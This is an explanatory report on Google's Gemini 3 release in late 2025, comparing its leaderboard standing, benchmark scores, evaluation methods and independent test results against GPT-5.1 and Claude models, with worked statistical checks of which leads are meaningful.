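# Gemini 3 and Google's return to the front of AI development in late 2025

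## What Google released and where it stood before

Gemini 3 is Google's third generation of general-purpose AI models, developed by its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The models answer questions, write code and interpret images, and they power the Gemini chatbot and parts of Google Search. Their main competitors in late 2025 were OpenAI's GPT models, which power ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Claude models.

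Google released the first Gemini 3 model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025. It was a preview version, but Google made it available that day to everyone in the Gemini app, to paying subscribers in AI Mode (the conversational section of Google Search), and to developers and companies through its cloud services. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it "our most intelligent model". Goldman (2025) reports in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout* that the launch followed weeks of hype on social media and an early-morning leak of the model's documentation.

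The release raised the question of whether Google again had the best AI model, but press accounts differed on whether it had fallen behind. Reuters (2025) wrote in *Google launches Gemini 3, embeds AI model into search immediately* that the new model appeared "on paper" to keep Google at the forefront. Smith (2025) wrote in *Gemini 3 and Antigravity, explained* that Google was trying to win back a position it had lost in 2022. Evidence supported both views, because Google's standing before the launch depended on the measure used.

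### Google before the launch

Google's researchers invented the transformer, the neural-network design behind every modern language model. According to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025), most observers regarded Google as the world leader in AI research before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In December 2022, Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red". Pichai upended the work of many groups, and Google moved staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments onto new AI products.

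Google already had LaMDA, a chatbot that could have rivalled ChatGPT, but it had reasons to hold back. Chatbots of the time mixed fact with fiction. They also threatened Google's search business, since a user who gets a full answer has less reason to click on an ad, and digital ads brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue. Fortune (2023) noted that Pichai later said the phrase "code red" was not his own, though he did not deny that someone at Google had used it.

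Google's first Gemini models, released in December 2023, drew a backlash over historically inaccurate images. AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, at one point included advice to eat glue and rocks. Google rose on the public leaderboards with Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025.

Google's claim to have led with Gemini 2.5 Pro rests on LMArena, a site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to Elo ratings in chess. Pichai wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had topped LMArena "for over six months". Snapshots of the leaderboard support a slightly weaker claim. On 27 May 2025, Google held first place for text with a rating of 1446, according to *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025), a page on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open. By mid-October,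 LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* had Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1451 but sharing first place with two Claude models and OpenAI's older GPT-4.5, because LMArena gives models the same rank when the votes do not clearly separate them. In web development, where voters compare working web pages, Gemini 2.5 Pro shared fourth place, 74 points behind GPT-5. Google had lost the text lead by the time Gemini 3 arrived. VentureBeat reported that Grok 4.1, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took first place with 1483 and kept it for a few hours.

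Unlike votes, which record the answers people prefer, a benchmark scores models on a fixed set of tasks, such as a few hundred exam questions with known answers. Google had trailed OpenAI and Anthropic on many benchmarks for months, according to *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks to measure capability, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 score nearly four points above Gemini 2.5 Pro. The uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap, from 143.4 to 152.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 147.2 to 156.2 for GPT-5.1, so the gap is probable at best.

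| Model | Release | LMArena, text | LMArena, web development | Epoch AI index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 (this version) | 1451 | 1402 | 146.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 1446 | 1472 | 144.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1437 | 1476 | 150.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 1445 | 1386 | 146.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | not yet released | not yet released | 149.8 |

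The LMArena ratings date from mid-October 2025. Epoch AI has kept adding models to its index since, so its column is a later estimate than readers had at the time. Even so, GPT-5 has the lowest text rating of the four models that LMArena had listed, but the highest score in both other columns. This discrepancy matters because in November Google would have looked ahead to someone who followed the text votes but behind to someone who followed benchmarks.

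Two competing models mattered most on launch day. One was GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released six days earlier, on 12 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes two versions, a quick one called Instant and a reasoning model called Thinking. Developers train a reasoning model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more time and computation but helps on hard problems. OpenAI emphasized manner as much as ability. Users had asked for a model that was pleasant to talk to, and the company described Instant as warmer and better at following instructions.

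Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September. It combines fast replies to simple queries and long deliberation on difficult ones in a single model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic sets AI coding record with new flagship Claude Sonnet 4.5 model* (2025). In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Anthropic called it the best coding model in the world and the strongest for building agents. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and takes many steps to complete a task. Anthropic said it had seen Sonnet 4.5 stay on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. To claim the best model overall, Google therefore had to beat both a popular general assistant and a specialist coding model.

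### The model

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) contains most of what Google has disclosed about Gemini 3 Pro. It is a short public document on the model's design, uses, limits and test results. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and developers also price model use by the token.

Gemini 3 Pro is a new model, not a modified or fine-tuned version of an earlier one. It accepts text, images, audio and video, but produces only text. Its context window, the amount of material it can process at once, holds up to 1 million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. A single output can be up to 64,000 tokens long. The model's knowledge cutoff is January 2025, ten months before its release, so for later events it relies on information from the user or tools such as Google Search.

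The design is a "sparse mixture-of-experts" transformer. An ordinary, "dense" transformer uses all of its parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts, on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called "experts". In each of these layers, a small component called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up those experts' outputs, weighted by their scores, and passes on the sum. The choice of experts can differ from token to token and from layer to layer. The label "expert" is a little misleading, because the router and the experts learn how to divide the work during training, and the division often doesn't match any subject a person would recognise.

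This design lets a model grow in total size without a matching rise in the computation each token needs. Google gives no numbers for Gemini 3 Pro, but Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, illustrates the effect. It has 235 billion parameters and activates 22 billion of them at a time, a little over 9%, according to Epoch AI's data. The design doesn't save memory, because the hardware must still hold every expert.

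In the first and largest stage of training, Google used web documents, code, images, audio and video. The model card also lists licensed data, text generated by other AI models, and data from users of Google's products, subject to Google's terms and users' settings. Google then trained the model on multi-step reasoning problems, including theorem proving, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. All the training ran on Google's own chips, called Tensor Processing Units.

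Google withheld the model's parameter count, its number of experts and the amount of computation used in training, which outsiders would need to compare its size and cost with those of other models. *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)* reports that Google also withheld details of the architecture and training methods. Google DeepMind attributes part of the improvement over earlier Gemini models to changes in the architecture, but does not describe them.

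Such secrecy was normal for a leading company in 2025. Epoch AI has no training-compute figure for GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 either, and it labels its estimate for GPT-5, about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, "speculative". The secrecy makes Google's position harder to judge, because the public documents do not show whether Gemini 3 Pro was better because it was bigger or because Google had found a better design or training method. A rival with enough money could match a bigger model fairly soon, but an advantage in design or training might last longer.

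### The Gemini 3 family

The name "Gemini 3" covers several products, and a result for one of them does not carry over to the rest. The main releases were:

- 18 November 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, in preview.
- 20 November 2025: Nano Banana Pro, formally Gemini 3 Pro Image, which makes and edits images. Google built it on Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro*; the date comes from Android Authority (2025).
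- 4 December 2025: Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that spends more computation on a question to get a better answer. Google had announced it on 18 November but first took extra time for safety testing. The mode explores several hypotheses in parallel, wrote Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*. Only subscribers to Google AI Ultra, at $250 a month, could use it.
- 17 December 2025: Gemini 3 Flash, a faster model at less than a quarter of the cost of Gemini 3 Pro, according to Kilpatrick (2025), in *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you*.
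- 19 February 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro, the date given in SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model for advanced reasoning tasks* (2026). Google developed it from Gemini 3 Pro and kept the same input and output limits, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) records.

Shortly before releasing Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google also upgraded Deep Think for science and engineering. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* calls the upgrade major. The mode kept its name, so Deep Think scores from December 2025 and the following spring come from different systems.

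### Four senses of "leading"

People who said in late 2025 that Google was ahead, or that OpenAI still was, often meant different things by "ahead", such as having the best scores, the most users, the strongest business or the best safety practice.

Each score, whether from a benchmark or from votes, applies to a particular model on a particular date. Scores are the most precise kind of evidence, but they become outdated fastest, and they can conflict, as the ratings before the launch show.

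ChatGPT had more users than the Gemini app, with 800 million a week against 650 million a month, according to figures Goldman cites. The gap is larger than it looks, because a monthly count includes people who opened the app once and did not return. Pichai also cited 2 billion monthly users of AI Overviews. That figure reflects Google's reach more than users' preference, because the summaries appear in ordinary search results whether or not the searcher wanted one.

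Reuters observed at the launch that the AI contest had been moving away from benchmarks and towards uses that make money. Google had a profitable search engine and a growing cloud division, which gave it access to customers and the income to keep paying for research. OpenAI was spending faster than it earned and counted on raising another $100 billion, Goldman reported on 2 December, the day after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" of his own. Google still faced an old threat to its advertising income, however. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who ran an AI search company, had told Grant and Metz in 2022 that people who got a perfect answer from Google would have no reason to click on its advertisements.

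Safety practice covers how thoroughly a developer tests a model for severe risks, which safeguards it adds and how much it publishes about both. Companies' claims about safety are hard to compare. Google called Gemini 3 its most secure model yet, and Anthropic had called Claude Sonnet 4.5 its most aligned, meaning the one whose behaviour best fits what its developers intend. Each company was comparing its new model with its own earlier ones, so we can't tell from these claims which of the two was ahead.

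## The benchmark scores Google reported

On launch day, Google DeepMind published results on 20 benchmarks for Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score on 19 of them. Nine of the 20 appear below.

| Test | What the model must do | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-written questions from over a hundred subjects | 37.5% | 21.6% | 26.5% | 13.7% |
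| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science | 91.9% | 86.4% | 88.1% | 83.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Work out the rule behind a grid puzzle from a few examples | 31.1% | 4.9% | 17.6% | 13.6% |
| MathArena Apex | Solve very hard problems from mathematics contests | 23.4% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| MMMU-Pro | Answer questions about images from 30 academic disciplines | 81.0% | 68.0% | 76.0% | 68.0% |
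| SimpleQA Verified | Recall short facts without looking them up | 72.1% | 54.5% | 34.9% | 29.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete tasks on a computer by typing commands | 54.2% | 32.6% | 47.6% | 42.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 76.2% | 59.6% | 76.3% | 77.2% |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending-machine business for a year | $5,478 | $574 | $1,473 | $3,839 |

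The scores for Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond come from models working without tools such as web search. With search and the ability to run code, Gemini 3 Pro reached 45.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, but Google listed no such figure for the other models.

Some of the largest jumps came on tests where earlier models had barely scored, such as ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few small grids before and after a transformation, and the model has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid (VentureBeat, 2025). The AI researcher François Chollet introduced this type of test to measure generalisation rather than memory. Gemini 3 Pro scored six times as high on ARC-AGI-2 as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

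Progress on other benchmarks was modest. On MMMLU, a test of general knowledge in many languages, Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.8%, compared with 91.0% for GPT-5.1 and 89.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pichai therefore overstated the gains a little when he announced that the new model "significantly outperforms 2.5 Pro on every major AI benchmark".

The full table also includes a weak result for one of the model's selling points, its context window of 1 million tokens. In MRCR v2, a model must pick out the right one of eight similar passages in a long text. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 77.0% in the 128,000-token version but only 26.3% at 1 million tokens. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 could not process texts that long.

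### What a score means

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified resemble ordinary paid programming work. They come from bugs that programmers had already reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

Suppose a user reports that a calendar program crashes on 29 February. The model is given that report and the program's code from before the bug was fixed. Working as an agent, it opens files, looks for the cause and edits the code, without access to the tests used to grade its fix.

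The grader then runs two sets of tests on the edited code. The first set, which the old code fails, checks that the fault is fixed. The second set, which the old code passes, checks that the model has not broken anything else. A task counts as solved only if the edited code passes every test in both sets.

A score of 76.2% corresponds to 381 of the 500 tasks. Every task comes with a written description, a known solution and an automatic check, so the score doesn't show what share of a programmer's job the model could do. The score also depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. SWE-bench Pro has a similar design but is more difficult, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Gemini 3 Pro scored 43.3% on those tasks, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026).

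Vending-Bench 2 scores a model on its average net worth after it runs a vending business for a simulated year. Gemini 3 Pro finished with 43% more than Sonnet 4.5 and nearly four times as much as GPT-5.1. Pichai's announcement presents this as evidence of better planning over long periods, which is fair as a comparison between models. In absolute terms the result was poor, because Gemini 3 Pro made less than a tenth of what a good strategy could. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, estimates that amount at roughly $63,000 a year, according to Sherwood News' *Gemini 3 is insanely good at visual reasoning*.

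### The coding exception

Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2% on SWE-bench Verified, the only one of the 20 tests it did not win. Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% and GPT-5.1 scored 76.3%. The ranking seemed to support Anthropic's claim to have the best coding model, though Sonnet 4.5's lead over Gemini 3 Pro was only five tasks.

To judge whether five tasks matter, we can treat the 500 tasks as a random sample of all the similar ones that the test's makers might have chosen. Another sample would have produced slightly different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a model that solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*):

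- Gemini 3 Pro: √(0.762 × 0.238 / 500) = 0.0190, or 1.90 percentage points
- Claude Sonnet 4.5: √(0.772 × 0.228 / 500) = 0.0188, or 1.88 points
- The difference between them: √(1.90² + 1.88²) = 2.67 points

By the usual 95% standard, a difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 5.2 points (about 26 tasks), before we can rule out chance. The actual gap is 1.0 point. GPT-5.1's lead over Gemini 3 Pro is half a task. A single run on 500 tasks can't give 76.3%, so that score must be an average of several runs or be based on a different number of tasks.

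This calculation assumes that each model faced a separate sample of tasks. Both faced the same tasks, which makes the comparison more sensitive, but still not sensitive enough. In the best case for Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 solved every task that Gemini 3 Pro solved and five more. If the two models were equally good, each of those five tasks would be like a coin toss, and five tosses all land the same way one time in 16, which is more often than the one in 20 that the 95% standard allows.

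So Google's table gives no good reason to rank the three models on this test. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* lists two of them in the opposite order, with Gemini 3 Pro at 73% and Sonnet 4.5 at 71%.

By the same rough arithmetic, some of Google's leads are too small to establish from the scores alone, though they may well be real. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and Gemini 3 Pro's lead of 3.8 points over GPT-5.1 falls short of the 5.9 points needed. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so the lead of 6.6 points there would have to be about 15. On the 30-question AIME 2025 mathematics exam, Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.0% and GPT-5.1 scored 94.0%, a difference of less than one question.

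By contrast, Gemini 3 Pro's 11-point lead over GPT-5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam is too large to be chance. The test has 2,500 questions, so a lead of 2.6 points would be enough to rule chance out. The 37-point lead on SimpleQA Verified is also far too large for chance. MathArena Apex has just 12 problems, and Gemini 3 Pro solved fewer than three of them on average, but the other three models solved almost none.

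### Deep Think and the cost of an answer

Google also published scores for Deep Think on launch day. The mode reached 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam and 93.8% on GPQA Diamond, both without tools. It scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2 when it could run code, and the ARC Prize, which organises that test, verified the result.

Google DeepMind describes Deep Think as an optional setting of Gemini 3 Pro, so its higher scores reflect extra computation per answer as well as the quality of the underlying model.

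Simple voting shows how extra computation can raise a score. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, with independent errors. If it answers five times and the majority decides, it will be right 68% of the time. With 25 answers, that rises to 85%. The model itself is unchanged, and each question takes 25 times as much computation. Deep Think's method is more elaborate, but it also uses more computation to improve accuracy.

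The effect can be large. In Google DeepMind's table for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published in spring 2025, xAI's Grok 3 scored 77.3% on AIME 2025 with a single attempt and 93.3% with several. That 16-point gap is wider than most of the gaps between rival companies in Google's launch table.

A fairer comparison for Deep Think is OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, the version of GPT-5 that uses more computation. *Gemini 3 model card leaked*, a blog post by Kellogg (2025), describes a launch-day chart in which Google included GPT-5 Pro. It scored 30.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, 88.4% on GPQA Diamond and 15.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Deep Think was well ahead on all three, but the chart didn't include the cost per question, so we still can't tell how much each company spent to get its score.

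The ordinary Gemini 3 Pro also beat GPT-5 Pro on all three tests, by 6.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam. This is better evidence for Google than any Deep Think score, because it is hard to attribute to Google using more computation on each answer.

More computation doesn't always help. GPT-5 Pro did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on ARC-AGI-2. When Google DeepMind later tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on cybersecurity tasks, Deep Think performed considerably worse than the ordinary mode after the testers took its running costs into account.

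### What Google controlled

Google's methodology documents describe some of the many decisions it makes when testing its own models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) covers the upgraded Deep Think of February 2026, and its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* covers a later model. Their general rules are nearly identical, and the notes in the launch table are consistent with them.

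Google chose the tests and the models to compare Gemini 3 Pro with. Kellogg pointed out that the main table left out GPT-5 Pro, Grok 4.1 and every Chinese model, though leaving out Grok 4.1 is easy to excuse because xAI had announced it only hours before. Google had also created some of the tests, including SimpleQA Verified (a cleaned-up version of an OpenAI test) and the FACTS suite, which measures factual accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.1 on FACTS by almost 20 points.

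A developer tends to build tests for abilities it is already working on, though a company's own test is not necessarily biased. OpenAI had a similar role in SWE-bench Verified. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that Kaggle, a data-science platform, would run FACTS and hold its private questions. This gives the test only limited independence from the model's developers, because Google owns Kaggle.

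Benchmark scores depend on the number of attempts allowed as well as the choice of test. Google's default is "pass@1", meaning that the model's first answer counts. Where a table specifies a "single attempt", Google DeepMind also rules out majority voting and parallel computation. On small benchmarks, Google averages several trials to reduce the effect of luck. The Deep Think document makes an exception for a test in condensed-matter physics, where it reports "pass@8" for every model, meaning that a model passes a question if any of its eight answers is right. A model with a 20% chance of answering correctly on each independent attempt would pass 83% of the time.

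For agents, the result also depends on the harness, the program that lets a model open files, run commands and see what happens. Google sensibly used the same harness, Terminus-2, for all the models on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In a later table, Google DeepMind reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% with Terminus-2 but 77.3% with OpenAI's own harness. The same table lists Gemini 3 Pro at 56.9%, up from 54.2% at launch with the same harness. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* likewise found that scores improved significantly after Epoch upgraded its test set-up.

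Web search creates another problem, because a model might find the answers online. For Humanity's Last Exam, Google DeepMind blocked websites likely to contain them, such as Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets.

Google took most of its rivals' scores from the rivals' own publications, using results from their highest reasoning settings where it could. This protects Google from accusations of running other companies' models badly. But scores in the same row can come from different harnesses, instructions and computing budgets, which makes the models harder to compare on SWE-bench Verified, where a single point separated them.

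When a rival model had no published score, Google ran the model itself. In February it left out some of these results for Claude Opus 4.6 because the model returned empty answers, and one for GPT-5.2 because of repeated timeouts.

Benchmark scores also depend on the choice of grading method. For the physics and chemistry olympiads in the February document, Google used Gemini to mark the answers against official solutions. Independent experts then confirmed that Deep Think's results were at gold-medal level. Grading SWE-bench Verified requires less judgement, because the edited code either passes the tests or fails.

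### How much weight the figures can bear

Google's figures are most convincing as a comparison between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google could test both models in the same way, and the new one did better on all 20 benchmarks, often by a wide margin. That pattern would require improbable luck or a lot of selective testing if the model had not really improved.

The comparison with GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 is less certain, but it did not depend only on Google's claims. The ARC Prize had verified the ARC-AGI-2 scores. By February, Google DeepMind was taking Gemini 3 Pro's result on Humanity's Last Exam from the leaderboard of Scale AI, which helped create the test, and Google's published figure was still 37.5%. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) also ranked Gemini 3 Pro first on MMMU-Pro in its own tests.

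On launch day, the independent developer Willison (2025) wrote in *Trying out Gemini 3 Pro with audio transcription* that he was waiting for outside confirmation of the scores but saw no reason to think they were wrong. After a few days with the model, he described it as Gemini 2.5 upgraded to match its leading rivals, a more modest verdict than 19 wins out of 20 would suggest.

A correct score can still be misleading if the model's training data included the questions or discussions of their answers. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because it concluded that they increasingly reflected how much a model had been exposed to the benchmark in training, and it advised other developers to stop using the test too. This problem affects all the companies in Google's table, including OpenAI, and the scores do not show which model benefited most.

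Developers try to prevent the problem by filtering their training data. Many benchmark authors put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find and remove every page containing it. Google's Dave Orr confirmed that the company searches for the contents of the tests instead of the string, according to *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*. This can catch a copied question even if someone has removed the string. But it can miss a page that carries the string and discusses the test in other words, so the article recommends filtering for both.

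## What independent testers measured

Google could not settle two doubts about its scores by itself. It had taken most rival models' results from their developers' publications, and nobody outside Google knew exactly what data Gemini 3 Pro was trained on. Independent testers can test every model with the same set-up, and some keep their questions secret so that they don't end up in training data.

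Independent testers who repeated Google's tests got similar results. On Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis measured 37%, against Google's 37.5%. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI (2025) measured 93%, about two questions better than Google's 91.9%. The previous record in Epoch's runs was 88%, and almost all of the gain came in organic chemistry rather than across the sciences. The largest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, where Epoch measured 73%, which is 16 of the 500 tasks below Google's figure. Chance or a different test harness could produce a gap of that size.

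### Artificial Analysis's index

Google gave Artificial Analysis access to Gemini 3 Pro before the release. On launch day, Artificial Analysis ranked the model first on its Intelligence Index, three points above GPT-5.1. It was the first Google model to lead the index, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had not done even during its months at the top of LMArena.

Artificial Analysis runs the ten tests in its index itself and averages the scores. Gemini 3 Pro came first in five of them: GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), LiveCodeBench (competition programming) and SciCode (programming for scientific research). On Humanity's Last Exam and SciCode, it beat the previous best score by more than ten points. If the ten tests count equally, a ten-point lead on one adds one point to the average, so these two tests would account for at least two of the three points separating Gemini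 3 Pro from GPT-5.1. The two models would then be nearly level overall on the other eight.

Gemini 3 Pro was slightly weaker as an agent. It came second on Terminal-Bench Hard, which tests work at a command line, and on τ²-Bench Telecom, which simulates technical support calls. In Google's own table, it had ranked first on the related Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Artificial Analysis later dropped three tests from the index because the best models had almost no room left to improve on them, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. One was MMLU-Pro, on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 90.1%. So at least one of the model's five first places came on a test that could already barely separate the leading models.

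### Knowledge and guessing

Artificial Analysis published its own test, AA-Omniscience, two days before the launch. It measures how accurately a model answers factual questions and whether it declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has one short, exact answer, such as a name or a date. Models answer from memory, without web search. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A second model marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

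If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of responses in those four groups, then:

- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 53%, a hallucination rate of 88% and an index score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Out of 100 questions, it would get 53 right. Of the other 47, it would answer about 41 (88%) wrongly and decline or get partly right the remaining six. The index is right answers minus wrong ones, which gives 12 here instead of 13 because the published percentages are rounded.

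The same arithmetic gives these results for other models, from the rates that Artificial Analysis published:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 53 | 41 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 81% | 39 | 49 | 12 |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 39 | 39 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 48% | 36 | 31 | 33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 16 | 22 | 62 |

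Gemini 3 Pro led on knowledge by 14 points but was among the worst at declining questions it could not answer correctly. Its hallucination rate was the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so Google had improved the model's knowledge without making it more likely to decline when it lacked the answer. If it had declined such questions as often as Claude Opus 4.1, with the same knowledge, it would have scored about 30 on the index instead of 13.

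Gemini 3 Pro was right about 56% of the time when it gave a full answer, so the 88% is not the share of its answers that were wrong. The Decoder's *Analysts say Google now leads the AI performance race* mistakenly reported the 88% as the model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 was right slightly less often, at 54%, so a user who has received an answer has roughly equal reason to trust either model. But Claude Opus 4.1 left a third of these very hard questions without a full answer, while Gemini 3 Pro attempted nearly all of them.

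Gemini 3 Pro scored eight points higher on the index than Claude Opus 4.1, the previous leader. That lead is too large to be chance, because with 6,000 questions a gap of about three points is enough to rule out chance. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the answers. Jackson and colleagues chose it because it agreed with human markers more closely than the alternatives they tried. Short, exact answers also leave little room for favouritism.

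The scale is a more serious limitation. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have ranked fourth of 36 when the test came out. The index is useful for comparing models that try to answer, and a score of 13 is low in absolute terms.

Artificial Analysis also used the accuracy score to guess at Gemini 3 Pro's size, which Google keeps secret. Among models of known size, bigger ones tend to recall more facts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) notes that Musk had just said Grok 4, the previous leader on accuracy, had 3 trillion parameters. Since Gemini 3 Pro beat Grok 4 by 14 points, Artificial Analysis suggested that Gemini 3 Pro might be much larger than its competitors.

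This is plausible, but recall also depends on which texts a model is trained on and how often those texts are repeated in training. Google has not disclosed that either. If the inference is right, Google's lead came partly from scale.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is mostly private, unlike most of the tests so far, whose questions anyone can download. Mathematicians wrote its problems from scratch. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days.

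Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives a model up to 1 million tokens to reason and run Python code. The model then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. Only the answer counts, so a model can score by finding the right answer without proving it.

Gemini 3 Pro set records on FrontierMath, scoring 38% on Tiers 1 to 3, the main set, and 19% on Tier 4, an extra set of exceptionally hard problems. Aigazine's *Gemini 3 Pro hits 38% on FrontierMath* gives Epoch's scores for GPT-5.1 as 31.0% and 12.5%. These percentages correspond to 109 of the 290 main-set problems for Gemini 3 Pro and 90 for GPT-5.1, and to nine and six of the 48 Tier 4 problems.

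By the rough arithmetic used for Google's table, Gemini 3 Pro's lead of 6.6 points in the main set falls just short of the 7.7 needed to rule out chance. Its lead of three problems in Tier 4 is too small to be conclusive on its own. Some further evidence in Google's favour is that Gemini 3 Pro solved nine of the Tier 4 problems. In an earlier round of tests, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved eight over two runs, and all the models Epoch had tested by then had solved nine between them.

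The test also had errors. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the full set. Epoch lists no score for Gemini 3 Pro on the corrected Tier 4, so its record there comes from the uncorrected version. Wrong official answers would mostly have caused correct solutions to be marked wrong, because a model is unlikely to make the same mistake as the problem's writer. The nine solved problems are therefore probably sound, but the errors make the exact gap between the two models less certain.

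### One scale for many tests

Epoch also combines results from dozens of benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. Testers don't run every model on every benchmark, so a simple average would favor models tested on easier ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, solves this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together, similar to how educational testing handles students who sit different exams.

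Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. The expected score of a model with capability *C* on a benchmark with difficulty *D* is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability *C* equals the benchmark's difficulty *D* should score 50%. The slope α controls how quickly the score rises as capability increases. Epoch fits *C*, *D* and α to all the known scores, then sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

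For example, Epoch gives ARC-AGI, the easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model at 149.6 should score 71% on it, and a model at 153.1 should score 83%. On WeirdML, a machine-learning test with the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, the same two models should score 58% and 65%.

Those two capabilities are Epoch's later estimates for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch recalculates the index as new results come in, and the ranges have narrowed:

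| Calculation | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with results to December 2025 | 154.0 (151.5 to 158.4) | 150.3 (148.8 to 152.0) |
| Epoch AI, with results to mid-2026 | 153.1 (151.3 to 155.1) | 149.6 (148.6 to 150.8) |

The two ranges overlapped slightly in December but no longer do, so the lead now looks real. It was also fairly small. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a 3.4-point gap equals roughly three months of progress.

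Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists ARC-AGI-2, Humanity's Last Exam and METR's time horizons among the index's components, so the index is not separate confirmation of the other results in this section.

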